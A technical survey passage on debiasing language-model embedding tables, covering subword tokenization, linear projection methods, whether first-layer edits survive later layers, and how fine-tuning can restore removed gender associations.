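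A word can have up to six forms in a vocabulary: lower case, initial capital or all capitals, each with or without a leading space. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, counted these forms in cl100k, a vocabulary that OpenAI released in 2022. They found that it stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each. A leading space can also determine whether a word is split. In cl100k, 5,178 words are a single token either with or without the space, and several tokens in the other form. For example, "together" is one token after a space but becomes "to" and "gether" without one.

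The rows for these forms differ from each other. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-style model on text in which every token had an artificial duplicate that was used interchangeably with it. The vectors of a token and its duplicate had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, compared with only about 0.4 for real near duplicates such as "now" and "Now". Merging the real near duplicates into single tokens made the models worse, by as much as training on 5–10% less data would.

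Some of the difference reflects meaning. As Schäfer and colleagues point out, " he" in "and he writes" is a pronoun, while "he" without a space can be a piece of "breathe". If a developer computes the gender direction from the row for "he" without a space, it will partly reflect words that have nothing to do with men. The form with a space is safer, but it can also be the first piece of a longer word. BERT has a similar problem because it does not mark the first piece of a word. If it split "hispanic" into "his" and "panic", the first piece would use the same row as the pronoun "his".

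So "the vector for *he*" is ambiguous in a model like RoBERTa, and a gender direction computed from one form may fit another badly. The similarity of 0.4 doesn't measure how badly, because it compares word vectors, and a gender direction is the difference between two word vectors. One precaution is to include every form, as *Guilt by Association* (2026) does when it measures gender bias in a model's predictions. It encodes "he", "she", "male" and "female" with and without capitals and leading spaces, and adds up the probabilities of all the resulting tokens. A developer could likewise compute the difference between "he" and "she" for each form and take the first principal component of those differences.

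### Applying the edit

Once the direction is known, linear projection no longer depends on words. It changes every row, including the rows for fragments and for every capitalised or spaced form. The operation also carries over to sums. If P = I − vvᵀ and the rows for the three pieces of "Kosovar" are a, b and c, then

P(a + b + c) = Pa + Pb + Pc

Any sum or average of the edited rows therefore also has no component along v. OSCaR also applies its rule to every row without a list, but it rotates each row by an angle that depends on where the row lies in the embedding space. Editing the pieces and then averaging them can therefore give a different vector from averaging first and then editing.

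Hard debiasing and the version of INLP in *OSCaR* need lists of words to exempt, but a word split into several tokens has no embedding row of its own. Suppose a tokenizer splits "councilwoman" into "council" and "woman". To exempt the whole word, a developer would have to leave the row for "council" unedited, which would also preserve any male association it has in sentences about councils. If the developer edits that row, only the "woman" half of "councilwoman" is exempt.

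A more ordinary problem is that a word list can omit some forms of a word. The list that Dev and colleagues used for the equalise step of hard debiasing pairs both "dad" with "mom" and "Dad" with "Mom", but it includes "king" and "queen" only in lower case, so the step would not equalise "King" and "Queen" at the start of a sentence.

INLP may also work poorly on a token table because the extreme rows it trains its classifiers on could include word fragments that lie far along the "he" minus "she" direction for reasons unrelated to gender. The classifiers would then find directions that separate fragments instead of male and female words.

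### How later layers put the word back together

A model must combine the pieces of a split word before it can use what it has learned about the word. Researchers call this detokenization. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes it as a core process in language models and argues that these models have an "inner lexicon", a store of word representations separate from the token vocabulary. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* gives an example from earlier work, in which individual neurons in the first layers responded to the two pieces of "Libertarian".

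Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process step by step. They took English words that Llama 2 stores as single tokens, split them into pieces, and compared the model's vector at the last piece with the one it normally computes for the whole word. For example, the model reconstructed "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructed "error" badly from "err" and "or".

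They then replaced the output of an attention step in the model's second layer in the "error" run with the corresponding output from the "poor" run, and measured how closely the result resembled the normal vector for "poor". Across 6,409 pairs of words that share their last piece, the average similarity to the other word's normal vector was about 0.43 before the replacement, compared with 0.95 in the other word's own run. The replacement closed 53% of that gap. Because both words in a pair have the same last piece, the difference came from the earlier piece through attention. A second experiment used words that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food". Replacing the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but replacing the output of the feedforward step closed 53%. Attention brings in a signal from the earlier piece, and the feedforward step combines it with the last piece.

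The same two stages appeared in all twelve models tested. The process took one to five layers in models that represent position by rotating vectors inside the attention step, and five to ten in models with a learned table of position vectors like BERT's.

Splitting a word into several tokens limits what an edit to the embedding table can do. "Poor" and "error" both use the row for "or", so changing that row to target one word also affects the other. A stereotype about Kosovars cannot be located in the row for "ar", which unrelated words also use. The model would have to attach the stereotype after recognising the combination of pieces, and projection leaves the rows distinct enough to allow this. A whole word such as "nurse" can also gain associations in later layers, but it has its own row, which may contain some of them.

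That conclusion is an inference, because Busigin and Pinter measured whether a model recovers a word and did not test for stereotypes. They also excluded words that are always split, as "Kosovar" is in BERT, because these have no whole-word vector to compare against.

### Workarounds

The easiest solution is to use only words that are single tokens. This works for "he" and "she", but it excludes words too rare to have their own token, including neopronouns. A direction estimated from single-token names would depend heavily on White names, and one for nationality would leave out people from countries the training text seldom mentions. Splitting neopronouns also seems to affect a model's behaviour. In *Tokenization Matters*, GPT-based models used pronouns consistently in 14.1% of cases after fine-tuning with ordinary byte-pair encoding, and in up to 58.4% with a tokenization method designed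 for neopronouns.

Another option is to average the vectors of the pieces, so that "Kosovar" gets the vector (a + b + c)/3. An average ignores the order of the pieces, and it works only if the sum of their vectors is something like the vector of the whole word. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) tested that assumption and found that sums of static subword vectors lined up fairly well with whole-word vectors in the Aya and Gemma families, but showed little structural similarity to them in the Llama models. The match improved in every model when the pieces first passed through the layers together, but the resulting vectors are no longer rows of the input table.

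*Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (2021) found a related weakness using factual questions. The accuracy of fastText, a static model, fell when the subject of a question had several tokens and the researchers averaged their vectors. BERT, which combines the tokens through attention, remained stable.

Some bias tests use a single piece instead. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) used the top-layer vector of a split word's first piece for both BERT and GPT. This is reasonable for BERT, where each token's vector can depend on the whole sentence. GPT processes text from left to right, so its vector for "ko" could not depend on "sov" or "ar", and the test would measure only a fragment of the word. Busigin and Pinter found the representation of the whole word at the last piece.

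The remaining approach builds a static vector from contextual ones. Kaneko and Bollegala average the vectors of a word's pieces within each sentence, then average the results over all the sentences that contain the word:

vᵢ(w) = (1/n) Σ Eᵢ(w, x)

where Eᵢ(w, x) is the vector that layer i computes for word w in sentence x, and n is the number of sentences. They cite earlier work by Bommasani and colleagues, who compared ways of producing such vectors and found averaging over contexts the best.

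This gives "Kosovar" a vector that reflects the whole word, but the vector belongs to layer i. In BERT it has 768 numbers, like a row of the table, so a developer could subtract a direction found at layer i from the table's rows, but the direction may not have the same meaning in both places. Kaneko and Bollegala avoid this problem because they don't edit the table. They retrain the model's layers with the averages as targets. The averages can also lose information. *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* built static vectors by passing words through BERT without any context, and these vectors worked significantly less well for recalling facts than BERT itself, whichever layer they came from.

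### Languages with gendered nouns

In many languages, the name of an occupation changes with the person's gender, and the two forms can be split differently. Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, studied translation from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew. Native speakers supplied pairs such as "Mediziner" and "Medizinerin", the male and female words for a doctor. The female forms tended to have more tokens, partly because they often add a suffix. The suffix is also ambiguous, since "-in" marks a woman in "Medizinerin" but not in "Berlin".

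The models translated stereotypical forms more accurately than unstereotypical ones, and this gap tended to be larger where the unstereotypical form had relatively more tokens (correlations between −0.37 and −0.41). Word frequency may explain this pattern, because rare words are both harder to translate and more likely to be split. When Eluz and colleagues accounted for the words' frequency in training text, they found no significant relation between token count and accuracy in any of the three languages. They had only 45 to 67 pairs per language, so they could have missed a modest effect.

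They also tried to reduce the bias directly, by fine-tuning only the token embeddings on sentences with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. This narrowed the gap in accuracy between male and female forms without harming the translations. But in German and Spanish, it widened the gap between stereotypical and unstereotypical forms. Adding the professions to the vocabulary as whole words helped little more in German and lowered translation quality by more than two points on BLEU, a standard measure. In Hebrew, it worsened both bias and translation quality.

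*Nichelle and Nancy* similarly found that models treated first names differently by race and gender even when the number of tokens was held constant. Token count also had an effect when race and gender were held constant. Keeping words whole would make the embedding table easier to edit, but these studies give little reason to expect it to remove the bias.

In gendered languages, a gender direction estimated from words may also mix grammar with social stereotypes. In Spanish, for example, "luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to isolate the grammatical part using about 6,000 inanimate nouns each in Spanish and French. They placed the nouns in neutral template sentences and averaged the token vectors of any noun that was split. The difference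 between the average masculine and average feminine vectors gave a better direction than two classifier-based methods. These vectors came from the models' final layer, so a developer editing the input embedding table would still need to find the corresponding direction there.

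## Does editing only the first layer change what later layers produce?

Projection removes the gender component from every row of the embedding table, but the later layers keep the weights they learned from the unedited rows. Whether predictions change depends on what those layers do with the edited vectors. Dev and colleagues tested this in 2019 with their inference probe. Their experiments on ELMo, an older recurrent model, are especially useful because the researchers froze ELMo, so further training could not alter its layers.

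### The probe and its measures

Each pair in the probe consists of a sentence about an occupation and one about a "man", "woman", "guy", "girl", "gentleman" or "lady", and the correct label is always "neutral". Dev and colleagues left out occupations that imply a gender, such as "nun" and "salesman", because "neutral" would be the wrong label for them.

For the premise "The driver owns a cabinet", one inference model gave these probabilities:

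| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man owns a cabinet | 0.497 | 0.238 | 0.264 |
| The woman owns a cabinet | 0.040 | 0.306 | 0.654 |

Swapping one gendered word changes the most probable label from entailment to contradiction. Dev and colleagues score neutrality with Net Neutral (the average probability of "neutral") and Fraction Neutral (the share of sentence pairs labelled "neutral"). Two threshold measures give the share of pairs whose probability of "neutral" is above 0.5 or above 0.7.

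For the two driver pairs alone, Net Neutral would be 0.272 and the other measures would be 0. The thresholds reflect how confident the model is. Before any edit, the ELMo model labelled 39.1% of the pairs "neutral", but it gave that label a probability above 0.7 in only 6.3% of all pairs.

| Model and edit | Net Neutral | Fraction Neutral | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, none | 0.387 | 0.394 | 0.324 | 0.114 |
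| GloVe, gender direction | 0.480 | 0.519 | 0.474 | 0.297 |
| GloVe, random directions | 0.362 | 0.405 | 0.323 | 0.118 |
| ELMo, none | 0.417 | 0.391 | 0.303 | 0.063 |
| ELMo, gender direction in all layers | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.363 | 0.079 |
| ELMo, random directions in all layers | 0.428 | 0.412 | 0.372 | 0.115 |
| ELMo, gender direction in layer 1 | 0.488 | 0.502 | 0.479 | 0.364 |
| ELMo, random directions in layer 1 | 0.414 | 0.402 | 0.309 | 0.062 |

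GloVe is the baseline because it has no contextual layers, so the edited vectors go straight into the inference model. Removing the gender direction improved all four measures and did not harm the model's ordinary performance. Accuracy on the test set of SNLI, the Stanford dataset of inference pairs that Dev and colleagues used for training, rose from 86.98% to 87.20%.

### What happened in ELMo

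ELMo produces three vectors of 1,024 numbers for each word. The first layer computes its vector from the word's spelling alone. The second and third layers come from a recurrent network that processes the whole sentence, so their vectors depend on context. Dev and colleagues trained an inference model on these vectors and left ELMo's weights unchanged.

The projection was tested on ELMo in two versions. In the all-layer version, ELMo processed the sentence normally, and the projection then removed a gender direction from each of the three layers' outputs. In the layer-1 version, the projection edited only the first layer's vectors, and the recurrent network computed the second and third layers from them.

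Debiasing all layers did no better than using random directions. Debiasing only layer 1 raised Net Neutral from 0.417 to 0.488 and the share of pairs above 0.7 from 0.063 to 0.364. Using random directions in layer 1 changed every measure by less than 3%. SNLI test accuracy fell from 88.37% to 88.04%.

This result suggests, but does not prove, that an edit to the first layer passes through the later ones. The inference model took a weighted sum of all three layers as input, and Dev and colleagues retrained it after each edit. Some of the gain could therefore have come directly from the edited first layer, even if the second and third layers had stayed just as biased.

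The all-layer experiment makes that less likely. The inference model received a projected first layer there too, but neutrality barely changed. The main difference was that the second and third layers had worked from unedited vectors. The gender directions may also have differed, since the layer-1 version used "he" minus "she" and the all-layer version relied on vectors averaged over a million sentences. A cleaner test would have withheld layer 1 from the inference model.

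Dev and colleagues suspected that random directions raised neutrality in the all-layer version only by damaging the model. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found a similar problem with INLP. In two of three cases, random projections affected the model's main task more than INLP did. This did not happen with two more precise methods, one of which projects along the difference between class averages. A gain is therefore weak evidence of debiasing if random directions can match it, and the layer-1 result is stronger because random directions could not.

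### Why the edit failed for nationality and religion

With GloVe, the projection weakened some stereotyped inferences about nationality. For example, the average probability that a sentence about a "rude person" entails one about an "Iraqi person" fell from 99.3% to 62.9%.

The same kind of edit to ELMo's first layer worsened the bias scores. For nationality, Net Neutral fell from 0.698 to 0.624, and the share of pairs above 0.7 fell from 0.597 to 0.484. For religion, that share fell from 0.524 to 0.391.

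Some of the published figures for these two biases are inconsistent. The three probabilities add up to 1, so "neutral" must be the most probable label whenever its probability is above 0.5. The 0.5 threshold score therefore cannot exceed Fraction Neutral, but for religion in unedited ELMo, the paper reports a threshold score of 0.700 and a Fraction Neutral of 0.651. The fall in neutrality is too large and too regular to result from this error, but small differences between these scores mean little.

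Dev and colleagues considered three explanations and tested one, that the directions they had found were poor. They tried estimating the directions from the names of countries and religions, and from the full word lists, which included the words in the test sentences and so should have given the edit an unfair advantage. Some versions did slightly better on some measures, but none made the predictions more neutral than unedited ELMo. Their stability check also counts against this explanation for nationality, because the direction from their eight training words had a cosine similarity of 0.67 with the one from the full list, compared with 0.60 in the equivalent check for gender. For religion, the similarity was only 0.41.

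The other two explanations remained hypotheses. One is that the predictions were already fairly neutral, so the edit distorted useful information and the scores fell back towards the average. The other is that the second and third layers reintroduce bias from the context, more for nationality and religion than for gender.

Distortion explains the fall in neutrality more simply than restored bias does. If later layers restored the bias, that could explain why the edit failed to help, but for neutrality to fall below its starting point, those layers would have had to add more bias than the edit removed. Removing random directions would have helped to test for distortion, as it did for gender.

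### How later layers can restore an association

Later layers can restore an association without further training. Projecting out "he" minus "she" makes the embeddings of those two words identical, but other gendered words still differ. In ELMo's first layer, the main direction in a longer list of gendered words had a cosine similarity of only 0.60 with "he" minus "she", so projection left √(1 − 0.60²) = 0.8 of its length. The probe uses "man" and "woman" instead of "he" and "she", and the model can still tell "man" from "woman".

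"Nurse" also stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", and a later layer can use that position to work out the association again. The made-up vectors from the earlier example of linear projection show how. With v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) as the gender direction, projection turned "nurse" into (1.6, −1.2, 2) and "engineer" into (0.8, −0.6, 2). Suppose a later layer has learned the weights u = (0.8, −0.6, 0), which are perpendicular to v, and adds to each vector x the amount

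(3 − 2(u·x)) v

For "nurse", u·x is 2, so the layer adds −v and restores the original vector, (1, −2, 2). For "engineer", u·x is 1, so the layer adds v, which gives the word a component of 1 on the male side, half of what it had before the edit. The layer's input had no gender component, so the layer used another difference that happened to correlate with gender.

The weights here are artificial, but pretraining favours similar weights in a real model, because the stereotype makes it easier to predict a pronoun near "nurse". *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019) penalised gender information in the input embeddings while training a recurrent model, and noted that this did not stop the other parameters from learning bias.

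In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the vector it received, an arrangement known as a residual connection. If x₀ is the vector that enters the first layer and Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the additions, the gender component after L layers is

v·x_L = v·x₀ + v·Δ₁ + v·Δ₂ + … + v·Δ_L

Projection makes the token's contribution to v·x₀ zero. The other terms can still be large, because the layers compute them from everything that remains in the vectors. (The equation is exact for models such as GPT-2, before the final rescaling. BERT rescales its vectors after every addition, so there it is only a rough guide.)

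*Amnesic Probing* (2020) found that later layers of BERT can recover information removed from an earlier one, though it tested grammar, not gender. It used INLP to remove a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from one layer, and then trained classifiers to find it in the layers above. The classifiers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when the removal was in any of the first seven layers, but about 17 to 46 points when it was higher up, perhaps because fewer layers remained to rebuild the information.

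The result was different when a mask replaced the word in BERT's input. After removal from the second layer, accuracy in the layers above was between 32.7% and 42.1%, while always guessing the most common class would give about 32%. This suggests that recovery depended largely on what was left in the word's own vector, and less on the surrounding words. The occupation is always visible in the inference probe, so the easier recovery, from the word's own vector, is possible there.

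### A direct test in a recurrent language model

*The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) has the clearest test of whether editing the input embeddings affects the last layer. The researchers trained a small recurrent language model on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 50,000 whole words. They then applied INLP to the input embeddings alone and measured bias in the model's last hidden states, without retraining anything or adding a classifier.

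Their measure compares sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" with the same sentence about a man or a woman. For each occupation o, it is the average over 276 templates of

similarity(o, man) − similarity(o, woman)

where each term is the cosine similarity between the last hidden states for two sentences. In the fully trained model, the bias of an occupation's input embedding had a correlation of about 0.6 with this score, so the two were related but far from identical.

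Three rounds of projection reduced the average bias in the last layer to just above 0.01. They barely affected perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, but a fourth round began to worsen it. This is good evidence that bias in the embeddings contributes to bias in the last layer, because only the embeddings were changed. The results also show the danger of stopping after one round, which reduced female bias in the embeddings but increased male bias there. In the last layer, that round mainly reduced male bias, and Van der Wal and colleagues could not explain why the two layers differed.

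The edit may have worked so well because this model stored gender in an unusually compact form. One embedding dimension was enough to separate male from female words with about 90% accuracy, compared with about 93% for the whole vector. After only one pass through the training text, gender was less concentrated, and the same edit was much less effective.

A transformer may not store gender so compactly. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a BERT model from scratch on 26 million words of Dutch books and looked for gender in its final layer. A classifier using the best single value of the layer's 768 predicted gender with just over 77% accuracy, but a classifier without that value still scored above 92%. The comparison is loose because the two studies looked at opposite ends of their models, but it gives a reason not to assume that three projections would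 work as well in BERT's embedding table.

### Edits at other depths

Kaneko and Bollegala compared debiasing the first layer, the last layer and all layers of five models related to BERT. Their method, which retrains the model instead of editing the table, aims to reduce

Lᵢ = Σ (vᵢ(a)·Eᵢ(t, x))²

where Eᵢ(t, x) is the vector that layer i computes for a stereotyped word t in sentence x, and vᵢ(a) is the average vector of a gendered word a at that layer. The sum is zero when every stereotyped word is perpendicular to every gendered one. A second term penalised changes to the model's vectors for sentences containing gendered words. The two terms had weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

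They concluded that debiasing the stereotyped words in all layers worked best. Their main evidence was the Sentence Encoder Association Test, a version of WEAT that puts the words into simple sentences, with scores averaged over all the layers. The advantage varied greatly between models:

| Model | Layers debiased | Test 6 | Test 7 | Test 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | All | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
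| BERT | First | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| BERT | Last | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| ALBERT | All | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| ALBERT | First | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| ALBERT | Last | 1.15 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

Debiasing all layers was clearly better than debiasing only the first for ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer. The differences were small for BERT, and debiasing only the first layer did better on one test.

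Kaneko and Bollegala also ran the inference probe on BERT to compare their method with the first-layer projection of Dev and colleagues. Net Neutral was 0.823 without debiasing, 0.855 with the projection and 0.878 with their method. The projection scored slightly higher on Fraction Neutral, 0.973 against 0.968. A control version of their method, which picked its target and gendered words at random from the combined lists, scored 0.858 on Net Neutral, about the same as the projection.

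That control was only partly random because its words came from lists of gendered and stereotyped words, so it probably still pushed some occupations away from some gendered words. Even so, it makes the projection's gain hard to interpret. The gain from debiasing all layers is also modest, at 0.020 over the control. All these scores are far above the 0.421 that Dev and colleagues found for BERT, but the two groups fine-tuned on different inference datasets.

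Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021), in *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, combined a first-layer projection with projections in every later layer. They first found a gender direction for each layer from two sentences that differed only in their gendered words. The directions in later layers were very similar to the one in the embedding layer, which suggested that later layers mostly pass on gender information from the embedding layer and add little.

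They then projected the gender direction out of the embeddings, fed the result into the next layer, found a new gender direction there, removed it too, and repeated this through the last layer. The new directions were much less similar to the original one. This is consistent with later layers encoding gender in other directions once the first is removed, but the method would return a direction at each layer even if little gender information remained.

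Applying the full series of projections changed predictions. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained small networks on BERT's frozen vectors to rate the strength of an emotion in a sentence, and compared sentences that differed only in the person's gender. For anger, the male version scored higher in 366 of 385 comparisons with the original system and in 212 after the projections. The average size of the differences also fell in most cases, with little loss of accuracy. But some gender information survived. A classifier that had to label every word male or female labeled 85.4% of neutral words male when it used the original final layer, and 71.9% after the projections. Because every layer was edited, these results don't isolate the effect of editing the embedding table.

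Other studies found the strongest effects at different depths. Klein and colleagues describe earlier work in which removing gender directions had the most effect in BERT's upper layers, from the seventh to the tenth, while changing a single attention head had very little effect. In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) found the largest effects in GPT-2's first two layers, counting the embedding layer as one.

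Jeoung and Diesner used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through one part of a system. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) had already applied it to gender bias in language models. For a prompt such as "The engineer said that", the measure of bias is

y = p(she) / p(he)

The researchers replace "engineer" with "woman" and record how y changes. To measure the effect of one neuron (one number inside the network), they keep the original prompt but give that neuron the value it would have had with "woman". The neurons with the largest effects were mostly in the first two layers. These layers also changed most when Jeoung and Diesner fine-tuned the model or debiased it by other methods, without editing the table.

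They suggested that harmful associations may originate in these layers, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that gender information near the input strongly influences the pronoun the model predicts. The two prompts differ in a single word, so at the embedding layer they differ only in that word's vector. Large effects there are partly a consequence of this design, and "woman" is also gendered by definition.

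The two findings about depth need not conflict. Even if much of the information enters at the bottom, the upper layers can be the most effective place to edit, because an edit there can remove whatever the layers below have added. After an edit at the bottom, all the later layers can still add more.

### Where recent studies find bias

Research from 2026 has studied newer models but has not settled on one location for bias. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, tested whether a classifier could distinguish stereotyped sentences from their opposites using only GPT-2's token embeddings. It was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 78.0% for race and 66.3% for gender. A classifier that used the outputs of all the model's attention heads did no better, at about 73%.

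The embeddings therefore contain information that correlates with stereotypes, but the classifier may have relied on how negative each word is. For example, one pair in the dataset completes a sentence about an ethnic group with either "dirty" or "clean". If the stereotyped word is usually the more negative one, a classifier can often pick it out without using any link between the word and the group.

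Switching off parts of the network had little effect on the models' preference for stereotypes. D'Souza set to zero the 400 neurons that mattered most to the attention-head classifier. On a scale where 50 means no preference for stereotypes, GPT-2's score moved from 55.97 to 55.85, and a small Llama model's from 58.22 to 57.68. D'Souza hypothesizes that residual connections carry the stereotyped association past the zeroed neurons, and that later attention heads can pick it up again from the original embeddings. If so, editing the embeddings has an advantage over editing the middle of the network, because no earlier copy of the association remains for later layers to use. D'Souza did not test that kind of edit, though setting single coordinates of the embeddings to zero reduced the likelihood of a stereotyped sentence by at most 0.71%.

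*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) located neurons connected with gendered wording in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Most were in early layers, though on one dataset Llama's were mainly in the first layer and the last few. The locations depended partly on the method used to find the neurons. Competing methods found more of them in later layers, but switching those neurons off had a weaker effect.

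Some associations may not be visible in the embedding table. *It's How You Ask* (2026) studied language features associated with women or men, other than explicitly gendered words, in a 28-layer Llama model. Linear classifiers on the average of a text's token embeddings performed no better than chance. One layer later, they identified the features with 96.2% accuracy, and accuracy peaked at 98.8% in the fifth layer. These features also influenced the model's answers, whereas the gender of the name at the end of a message did not. It is not obvious how a projection estimated from "he" and "she" could remove this signal, because the classifiers can detect it only after the model has begun to combine the tokens.

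## How could fine-tuning put the removed association back?

Later layers can rebuild part of a stereotype from an edited embedding table without any further training. Fine-tuning can bring it back in two more ways. It can change the table's rows so that they regain a component along the gender direction v, or it can teach the later layers to link occupations with gender using whatever the edit left in place. The arithmetic of training shows that both are possible, but only experiments can show how often they happen.

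### Through the table

Each training step computes a gradient, which lists how fast the model's error would rise if each parameter increased slightly, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. A one-time edit by linear projection sets every row's component along v to zero, but fine-tuning can change it. If a row's gradient has any component along v, the next step makes that row's component non-zero again.

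Suppose the table has two dimensions, v is (1, 0) and points from "she" towards "he", and the edited row for "nurse" is (0, 0.8). With a gradient of (0.2, −0.1) and a step size of 0.1, the new row is

(0, 0.8) − 0.1 × (0.2, −0.1) = (−0.02, 0.81)

"Nurse" is now slightly on the female side. If its component before the edit was −0.2, ten such steps would fully restore it. A later gradient with the opposite sign would cancel the first one, so the association returns lastingly only if the training examples push "nurse" toward the female side more often than toward the male side.

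There is a reason to expect some component along v in these gradients. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, BERT's inference classifier reads only the final vector of the special marker before the text. The error signal therefore reaches the row for "nurse" by travelling back through all twelve layers, and those layers start with the weights they learned from the unedited table. Let W be a weight matrix that multiplies the word's vector x, and let δ be the gradient of the error with respect to the result, Wx. The gradient for x is then Wᵀδ, and its component along v is

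v·(Wᵀδ) = (Wv)·δ

The edit changes x but not W. If the layer responded to gender along v before the edit, Wv is still as large as it was, and the gradient's component along v is zero only when δ happens to be perpendicular to Wv. Because W is unchanged, a row that regains even a small component c along v immediately adds cWv to the layer's output, and the model needs no retraining to use it.

The projection made the rows for "he" and "she" identical, but the two words appear in different sentences. They therefore receive different gradients during fine-tuning, and their rows separate again, though not necessarily along v. A developer who checks the fine-tuned table only along v could miss a gender distinction that has come back in another direction.

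### Through the later layers

Fine-tuning also changes W. In the simplest form of training, one step on an example containing x changes the matrix by −ηδxᵀ, where η is the step size. If y is the vector of some other word, its output Wy changes by

−η(x·y)δ

A training step on a vector x with no component along v therefore leaves the matrix's response to v unchanged. But the step does change the matrix's response to other words, in proportion to their dot product with x. Since "nurse" and "receptionist" remain neighbours after projection, training on examples that link nurses with women could lead the model to link receptionists with women too, even if the word "receptionist" never appears in the task data.

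This kind of learning can be done by changing few weights. ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024), in *LayerNorm*, fine-tuned the large version of BERT by training only its layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. This meant training 51,202 of about 334 million parameters. On MNLI, an inference dataset with more varied sentences than SNLI, the model reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when all parameters were trained. Training 51,202 randomly chosen parameters instead gave 81.1%.

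They did not measure bias, but a small example shows how such weights could bring a gender component back. In the made-up vectors from earlier, v is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and projection turned "nurse" into (1.6, −1.2, 2) and "engineer" into (0.8, −0.6, 2), both with a component of zero along v. Suppose training halves the weight on the first coordinate and changes nothing else in the model, including the embedding table. If we ignore the rescaling to a standard size, "nurse" becomes (0.8, −1.2, 2), with a component of −0.48 along v, and "engineer" becomes (0.4, −0.6, 2), with a component of −0.24. "Nurse" is now further to the female side than "engineer".

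With enough training, later layers can learn what words mean even if the embedding table doesn't encode it. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) trained language models on frozen embeddings that represented only the visual shapes of characters. These models did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, than models with the same architecture and trainable embeddings. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) froze the table throughout pretraining and found that wide models in the standard set-up did about as well with a frozen table as with a trained one, although narrow models became unstable. Models with frozen tables must have learned anything they know about nurses in the layers above the table. However, both results come from pretraining, which uses far more text than fine-tuning.

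### What a maintained projection blocks

A maintained projection multiplies the table by P = I − vvᵀ every time the model runs. If e is a stored row, the later layers receive Pe. Let g be the gradient for the vector they receive. By the chain rule, the gradient for the stored row is Pg, and

v·(Pg) = 0

In the two-dimensional example, the gradient (0.2, −0.1) becomes (0, −0.1), and the row moves from (0, 0.8) to (0, 0.81). Even if the stored row were (−0.5, 0.8), the later layers would still receive (0, 0.8). The position and sentence vectors that BERT adds afterwards may have components along v, but these don't depend on which word is in that position.

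Adam, the optimiser that people normally use to fine-tune BERT, scales the step for each coordinate separately, so the stored row can drift along v even though its projected gradient is always perpendicular to v. For example, suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the projected gradient is (0.08, −0.06). Adam's first step moves each coordinate by about the learning rate η, so the row changes by about (−η, η), which has a component of 0.2η along v. This drift is harmless while the projection stays in place, but it would affect the embeddings if the developer removed the projection after training. Multiplying the finished table by P once and saving the result avoids the problem.

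Even with the projection in place, the embedding rows can still move in BERT's other 767 directions, and the later layers can still learn from the task data.

### Freezing the table, training adapters, or projecting only at test time

A developer can also edit the table once and then freeze it. Freezing preserves any edit exactly, even one such as OSCaR that is not a projection, because it stops the embeddings from moving in any direction. It seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) froze BERT's word embeddings while fine-tuning it to recognise paraphrases. The F1 score was 89.3, compared with 89.4 when the embeddings were trainable, a difference well within the variation between runs. They reported similar patterns on other tasks.

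In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) froze the embeddings and a growing number of layers from the bottom up. Accuracy on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, did not fall much until they also froze the last two layers. A model can therefore learn the task almost entirely in its upper layers, and it could learn an association there too, even with the embedding table frozen. Dev and colleagues tried freezing the first layer in preliminary RoBERTa runs, but their measures varied too much, so they went back to letting it change.

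Adapter methods have much the same effect on the table. ValizadehAslani and Liang describe adapters as trainable modules that a developer adds to a frozen model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used relative, keeps each chosen weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction to it:

W + BA

where B and A are much smaller matrices. Developers usually apply it to matrices in the attention and feedforward steps, which leaves the table E unchanged. Some also train E, for example when they add new tokens, so it is worth checking before assuming that an edit is safe. The correction BA can itself learn a gender association from the directions that remain in the edited rows.

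In test-only projection, the developer fine-tunes the model on the unedited embedding table and applies the projection only when the model is in use. This removes the component along v from the table's output, but the later layers have already adapted to the task with that component present. They may rely on it and can't adjust to its loss, and they keep anything they have learned from correlated directions. In Dev and colleagues' experiment with BERT, this order made predictions slightly less neutral than no projection at all.

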